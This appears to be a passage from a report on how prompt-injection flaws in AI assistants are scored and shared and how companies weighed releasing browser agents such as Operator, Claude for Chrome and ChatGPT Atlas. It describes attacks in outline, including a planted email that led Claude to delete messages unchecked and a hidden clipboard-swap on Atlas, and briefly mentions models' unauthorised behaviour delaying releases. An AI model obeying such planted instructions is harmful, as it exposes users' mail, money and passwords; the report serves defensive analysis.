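Most entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything. In the simplest case, the score is the sum of a number for impact and a number for how easily an attacker can exploit the fault. For EchoLeak, the security firm Intruder lists 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for ease of exploitation, which gives 7.5, or "high". *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same fault at 9.3, or "critical".

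Scorers can agree on how EchoLeak worked and still give it different scores. If a scorer decides that the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, the formula changes and the same answers to the other questions give 8.6. If the scorer also assumes that the attacker can alter a little data, the score is 9.3. It is hard to say where the component ends in an assistant that reads mail, files and chats, so either decision about the spread of damage is defensible.

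SearchLeak's scores differ too. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the fault critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores would differ by this amount if only one of them counted the victim's single click as user interaction. A company that repairs everything above 7 first would treat the fault as urgent only under the higher score. CVSS also measures only crudely how reliably an attack works, so an injection that succeeds one time in 50 may get the same score as one that always succeeds.

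The public entries are often too brief to help anyone build a defence. Microsoft's notice for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes the flaw in a single sentence about command injection that could apply to hundreds of products. Readers had to wait for Varonis to explain that the attack combined a link, a planted prompt and Bing. When ReLeak became public, two of its three CVE numbers were still marked "reserved", meaning the public records had no details yet. The third had a severity score of 8.6.

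An entry can also be filed under a product that the people who need it won't search for. MITRE's catalogue entry for Rubrik's finding describes a fault in Azure Kubernetes Service, a system for running software in the cloud, that an authorised attacker could exploit locally. Microsoft's own notice describes it similarly. This is accurate, because the faulty code was in that service, but a customer who searched for Copilot faults would probably not find the entry, or learn that a document uploaded to Copilot could set off the attack.

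### Sharing incidents, and what stays private

CVE numbers identify faults in products, so they are less suited to recording attacks. In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 other organisations started a separate initiative for sharing AI incidents. A company can submit an account of an attack or accident, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing it to trusted members. Anonymity encourages companies to contribute, but it makes the reports harder to check, and readers may not realise that an incident involved a product they use.

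The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in July 2024, mainly writes shared guidance. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 it published a framework for responding to AI incidents. Such a guide can help a company decide in advance which logs to keep and who may switch a product off, but it doesn't contain information about recent attacks on competitors.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. A small group of companies with a confidentiality agreement can exchange working attacks that would be dangerous to publish. But the thousands of smaller companies that build products on these models receive the information only if a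 member passes it on. The members have published too little about these exchanges for outsiders to tell how often they lead to a repair.

Several kinds of information usually appear in none of these channels. Companies rarely publish attacks their filters stopped, faults their own testers found before release, or reports they rejected. Jailbreaks usually don't get a CVE number. Private bounty programmes often require researchers to keep their findings confidential. Some attacks also go undetected. The Cloud Security Alliance repeated Varonis's warning that flaws such as SearchLeak are extremely difficult for security teams to notice.

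Public records can also overstate harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The reasoning for its entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) treats the fault as having directly caused harm, although The Hacker News described only what attackers could have done. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but researchers built the attacks and reported them to Microsoft. Counts based on such records will include some thefts that are not known to have happened and miss others that nobody noticed or reported.

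## Deciding whether and how to release the product

No combination of training, filters and restrictions stops every attack on an assistant, so a company that waited for complete safety would never sell one. Companies therefore have to weigh the remaining risk against the product's value to users and the drawbacks of waiting. The company collects the revenue from a launch, but a successful prompt injection mostly harms the user whose mail the attacker steals, or the people who wrote to that user.

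The head of the product gains most from launching on time, so a company does better to give the final decision on the release to someone who will also be held responsible for the losses. OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the person who approved its browser agent when announcing it.

A written limit on risk makes it easier to decide against a release. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent that used websites for people. Under the limit in that document, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below, after safeguards, on dangers related to weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI also listed prompt injection as a risk but didn't score it, so the limit would not have stopped the release no matter how easily a web page could hijack Operator.

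### How prompt injection delayed Operator

OpenAI delayed releasing its agent because of concerns about prompt injection, according to a report by the news site The Information, which Landymore summarises in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*. One danger was that an agent sent to buy something might land on a malicious site containing instructions to open the user's email and steal credit card details. Microsoft and Anthropic had already released agents. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised that Anthropic had done little more than advise developers to keep its agent away from sensitive data.

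The Decoder reported in January 2025 that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. OpenAI released its own agent, Operator, as a research preview on 23 January. The account of OpenAI's delay relies on what employees told a news outlet, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay lasted or which defences OpenAI added during it.

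A delay is easiest to justify when the company is waiting for something specific. Engineers might finish a new check on outgoing links in six weeks, but they may never find a cure for prompt injection. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which is a different problem from attacks on the product. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was also the model's own unauthorised behaviour. Operator is therefore the better precedent for a company worried about prompt injection.

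### Options between launch and refusal

Some critics think companies should not build certain products at all. In August 2025, Willison wrote that he strongly expected the whole idea of a browser extension that acts for its users to be fatally flawed. Anthropic announced one two days later, and he repeated his view in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), though he gave Anthropic credit for spending most of its announcement on the risks. Companies usually choose something between refusing to build a product and launching it to everyone.

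A limited preview caps the number of possible victims and lets the company pick careful users, but it is less useful for learning about attacks. If 1,000 testers each ran ten tasks a day and encountered an injection in one task out of 100,000, the group would encounter about nine injections in three months. The company would learn a lot about how people use the product and which sites they visit, but would still need its red team to find out how well the defences work.

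A company can also release the product to paying users first. There are fewer of them, and their fees help pay for support and monitoring. But paying users aren't necessarily better at spotting an attack, and they may be the most likely to connect an agent to their work accounts.

Reducing the agent's powers protects all users, including those who never read a warning, but it also takes the feature away from all of them. If a protection is optional, users who decline it keep the feature but remain exposed.

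Finally, a company can withdraw a product after release. This is easy for a feature that runs on the company's own servers, but harder for a browser that holds people's bookmarks and passwords. When OpenAI announced the end of its Atlas browser, it gave users about 30 days to move. OpenAI warned in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates, so a withdrawal can put users who are slow to switch at greater risk. It also told users to treat exported cookies (small files that can keep a person signed in to a site) as sensitive data.

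### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic first offered its Claude for Chrome extension to only 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. The company said in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. It had run 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. In one attack, an email posing as a notice from the user's employer about "mailbox hygiene" asked for messages to be deleted, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user.

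New safeguards lowered the attack success rate on the main test to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, including hidden form fields, they lowered it from 35.7% to zero. Because some attacks still succeeded on the main test, Anthropic kept the preview small. It also blocked Claude from financial services sites and a few other categories, and looked for testers whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical. These limits made the product less useful, since banking and medical paperwork are among the chores people most want to hand over.

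In November 2025, Anthropic expanded the preview into a beta for all Max subscribers and said its progress against injections had informed the decision. Its evidence included the test in which the new safeguards cut the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. In August, the company had said only that it wanted rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Without a published target, outsiders can't tell whether 1.4% met a standard Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic opened the beta to every paid plan on 18 December, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

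Anthropic later replaced this test with a harder one, and the results make the November evidence look weaker. On the new test, Anthropic found that 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. That is a reduction of about a twentieth, whereas the same generation of safeguards had reduced successful attacks by more than four fifths on the old test.

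This comparison is rough because the two tests also differed in their grading and in whether the model reasoned at length before acting. Even so, Anthropic had widened access partly because of a result that depended heavily on which attacks it tried. It deserves credit for publishing the evidence of this.

Newer models and filters resist attacks much better. When Anthropic made the Claude in Chrome extension generally available in 2026, it reported that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with all safeguards on. The extension is now available on every paid plan, and its side panel starts in a mode that approves actions automatically unless a classifier flags them. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* nevertheless tells users that the product "is still risky".

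### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI moved faster, launching its Atlas browser in October 2025 for Mac users worldwide, including those with free accounts. It released the browser's agent mode as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, so that feature also went to paying users first, but OpenAI didn't cap their number at 1,000.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists the limits on the agent. It could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it paused unless the user was watching, which OpenAI called Watch Mode. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to their accounts. This removed much of what an attacker could steal, but it also prevented the agent from reading users' mail or ordering from their usual shops.

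OpenAI said that it had spent thousands of hours on red teaming and that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Its launch post, unlike Anthropic's in August, gave no attack success rate. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post had too little detail about prompt injection. Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a longer explanation the day after the launch, in which he called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

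By then outsiders were already sharing attacks. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks that could* (Nolan, 2025) describes one that a user demonstrated within two days of the launch. When the agent clicked a button on a web page, a hidden command replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. If the user later pasted the link into the address bar, a fake sign-in page could collect their password.

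OpenAI's two special modes probably wouldn't have stopped this attack. It works even if the agent isn't signed in to anything, and the page with the buttons doesn't have to belong to a bank. The agent does nothing that looks dangerous, and the harm comes later, when the person pastes.

Nolan also reported that, hours after the launch, Brave published a post about attacks on AI browsers. Brave's examples involved two other browsers, Comet and Fellou, so they are evidence about AI browsers in general more than about Atlas. All of these were demonstrations, so they show that attackers could fool the agent, but not how often anyone tried it on a real user.

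OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection, and two months after the launch the company gave all Atlas users a more resistant model. It also advised them to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action their email needed. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it lose some of the convenience that OpenAI was selling.

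In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August, giving commercial reasons. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* quotes OpenAI's James Sun as saying that persuading people to change browsers was harder than adding features to the ones they already used. Atlas had only been released for the Mac. According to HUMAN Security figures reported by PPC Land, Atlas accounted for 20.3% of web traffic from agents in May 2026, compared with roughly 47% for Comet.

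Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI moved the Atlas agent into the ChatGPT desktop app, where it has a browser that can sign in to accounts and download files. The agent could not download files when Atlas launched, so OpenAI has since given it more power. The closure of Atlas is therefore not evidence that browser agents proved too dangerous to sell.

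OpenAI's quick launch brought it many users, and Sun said that lessons from them had shaped the new app. But the launch also exposed far more people to a version of the agent that OpenAI improved only two months later, and it drew bad publicity within days. Anthropic avoided most of that exposure but risked losing users to rivals during the months when few people could install its extension. Anthropic still has its extension, while OpenAI has closed its browser, Atlas, for reasons that had little to do with security, so the outcome doesn't prove that caution was the better choice. A fair comparison would need the number of users whom attackers harmed through each product, which neither company has published.

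### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off features an attacker could use to send data out. OpenAI first offered it to large organisations, schools and healthcare customers in February 2026, then extended it to personal accounts and small businesses in June.

Lockdown Mode is mostly deterministic. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it makes no live request that could carry a secret to an attacker's server. The setting disables agent mode and deep research (a feature that searches many sources and writes a report). ChatGPT may not show images in its answers and can't download files to analyse, and code written in its Canvas workspace can't use the network. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with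 its protections. Users can still upload files and generate images.

Many attacks still work when Lockdown Mode is on. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, a prompt injection in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still change an answer. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or what ChatGPT remembers between conversations.

Connected apps are another gap. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every app in an organisation's workspace, and an administrator chooses which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any app the organisation doesn't trust, or letting a trusted app write anything an attacker might see. For example, an app that posts comments on a public page could publish a stolen password without contacting a suspicious server.

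OpenAI attaches an "Elevated Risk" warning label to a short list of features. In Codex, the label appears next to the setting that gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of the risks. OpenAI says it will remove a label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It didn't set an attack success rate at which it would do this, so users who see that a label is gone won't know why OpenAI was satisfied.

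### Whether users should choose

OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. The main argument for leaving it optional is that people's risks differ. A journalist with confidential sources has much more to lose than someone looking for a recipe, and only the journalist would gain from giving up live web pages. If OpenAI imposed the setting on everyone, it would in effect stop selling an agent. Stuckey similarly said that the loss of features was worthwhile for people with an elevated risk.

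Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised the setting because its protections don't depend on a model that an attacker could also fool. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from someone determined to steal their data. OpenAI's description supports him, since the company would have little reason to offer the extra restrictions otherwise.

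The main argument against relying on user choice is that users know too little to choose well. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that most people who download AI browsers don't understand what they are sharing, so "they're not really opting in knowingly". People who turn on an advanced security setting are likely to be careful already, while those who have never heard of prompt injection will keep the default.

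Other people are also at risk, because a user's mailbox contains their messages and they had no say in the settings. Lockdown Mode is also easy to drop, because a user can turn it off for a single chat. Some users will probably do this when a task needs a live website, which may be when the agent is most exposed.

Letting users choose whether to restrict a product works best when the person choosing understands the risk and bears most of the loss. An administrator who sets the policy for a law firm comes closer to this than a member of the public. For personal accounts, a company could, for example, turn on the restrictions by default when a user connects a mailbox or health records, and explain what turning them off would allow. More people would complain about missing features, but fewer would be exposed just because they hadn't opened a settings menu.

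### A release calculation

Suppose a browser agent carries out 1 million tasks a day and encounters a planted instruction in ten of them, or 3,650 a year. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, the attack success rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the new safeguards. At those rates, about 292 attacks a year would succeed against the model alone, and about 51 with the safeguards.

The company could stop some of the 51 remaining attacks each year by asking users to confirm 5% of tasks. This would add 50,000 interruptions a day, or 18.25 million a year. Even if users stopped all 51 attacks, the product would interrupt people about 357,000 times for each attack stopped.

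In general, let a be the share of tasks the agent asks about, q the share that meet an injection, and p the attack success rate without confirmations. If users stop a share c of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the number of interruptions for each attack prevented is

a / (q × p × c)

The number of tasks cancels out, so a small company faces the same trade-off as a large one, though the large one will have more victims.

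If each confirmation takes ten seconds, the 357,000 needed to prevent one attack take about 990 hours. If users' time is worth $30 an hour, that costs about $30,000. The confirmations are worthwhile only if an average successful attack does more damage than that. Emptying a small firm's bank account might do that much damage, but stealing a holiday itinerary wouldn't.

The answer changes greatly with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them from the original case.

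| Assumption | Attacks that succeed each year without confirmations | Interruptions per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Original case (1.4% success) | 51 | 357,000 |
| 8.0% success | 292 | 62,500 |
| 16.7% success, as in Anthropic's harder test | 610 | 29,900 |
| 100 tasks a day meet an injection | 511 | 35,700 |
| The agent asks about only 0.1% of tasks | 51 | 7,100 |
| Users stop only 13.6% of attacks | 51 | 2.6 million |

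The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, which raises the cost of preventing one attack to about $220,000. The company's most promising change is to ask about fewer tasks, but this works only if the agent picks the right tasks to ask about, such as payments and messages to new addresses.

The least certain number is the share of tasks that involve an injection, which Google's survey of web pages didn't measure. The true share could be ten times higher or lower than assumed here, and it will differ between someone who reads three news sites and someone whose job is to open email from strangers.

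The success rates of 8.0% and 1.4% are also uncertain. They come from a test with a persistent attacker, so the cruder injections that Google mostly found might succeed less often. But attackers can reuse a text that works, so an average of 51 a year could mean several years with few victims and then a day with hundreds.

A company can use the same method to estimate the cost of a delay. Suppose each task saves its user five minutes, and better safeguards will be ready in a month. Launching now at the 8.0% rate would allow about 24 successful attacks that month and save users 2.5 million hours, worth $75 million at $30 an hour. On these figures, waiting makes sense only if an average attack costs more than about $3 million.

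That result should make a company doubt the calculation as well as the case for waiting. The five-minute saving is the kind of estimate a product team supplies, so it may be too high, and users may get much of that saving from an older tool in the meantime. The calculation also lets a few minutes saved by each of a million people offset one person losing their savings, although the people who gain won't pay the person who loses. A small preview avoids much of the problem. At 10,000 tasks a day, the company would expect only about one successful attack every four months, even at the 8.0% rate.

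### Competitors, customers, insurers and the law

Competition makes it harder for a company to delay a release. When Atlas appeared, Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) noted that Perplexity already had Comet, and that Google and Microsoft owned browsers to which they could add AI features. Anthropic had said its own safety work was urgent partly because other browser agents were arriving. A company can honestly argue that it should release its product because users who can't get it may choose a less safe one. But every competitor can make the same argument, and each launch makes it more persuasive to the others.

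OpenAI's behaviour suggests how strong this pressure is. In January 2025, its co-founder criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent too freely. By October, OpenAI was offering its browser agent to all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac, while Anthropic's extension was still in a small preview.

Business customers push the other way because they can make demands before they sign a contract. Several of the controls described above look like responses to such demands. OpenAI let Enterprise customers use Atlas only if their administrator enabled it, and offered Lockdown Mode to organisations months before offering it to individuals. Anthropic lets administrators restrict its extension to approved sites. A customer could also ask for prompt notice of incidents, access to logs, and new tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

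A vendor is unlikely to promise in a contract that no injection will succeed. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes Mick McNeil, who runs a company that sells an agent platform, as saying "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". His company has an interest in leaving responsibility with the banks that buy from it, but he is right about the limits of the defences. A bank that accepts such terms should account for the remaining risk in its decision, because its customers will expect it to repay stolen money whoever wrote the software.

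Insurance could cover some of that loss. In the example above, a charge of one cent per task would raise $3.65 million a year, or about $71,000 for each of the 51 successful attacks. These attacks are awkward to insure because victims may never notice a theft of data or be able to prove how it happened, and because one working injection could hit thousands of customers of the same assistant on the same day. Insurers prefer losses that happen independently, as most house fires do. An insurer may therefore cap its payments, or ask for approvals and logs before it offers cover.

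So far, the law regulates some machine learning products more than others. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a company still has to decide what level is appropriate and justify that decision.

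High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants, so Article 15 would cover the product that a candidate tries to fool with hidden text in a CV. A general assistant that summarises email would usually fall outside it, even if an attacker could do more damage there. According to The National Law Review, an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the pressure to secure a CV-screening tool will come more from the employers who buy it than from Article 15.
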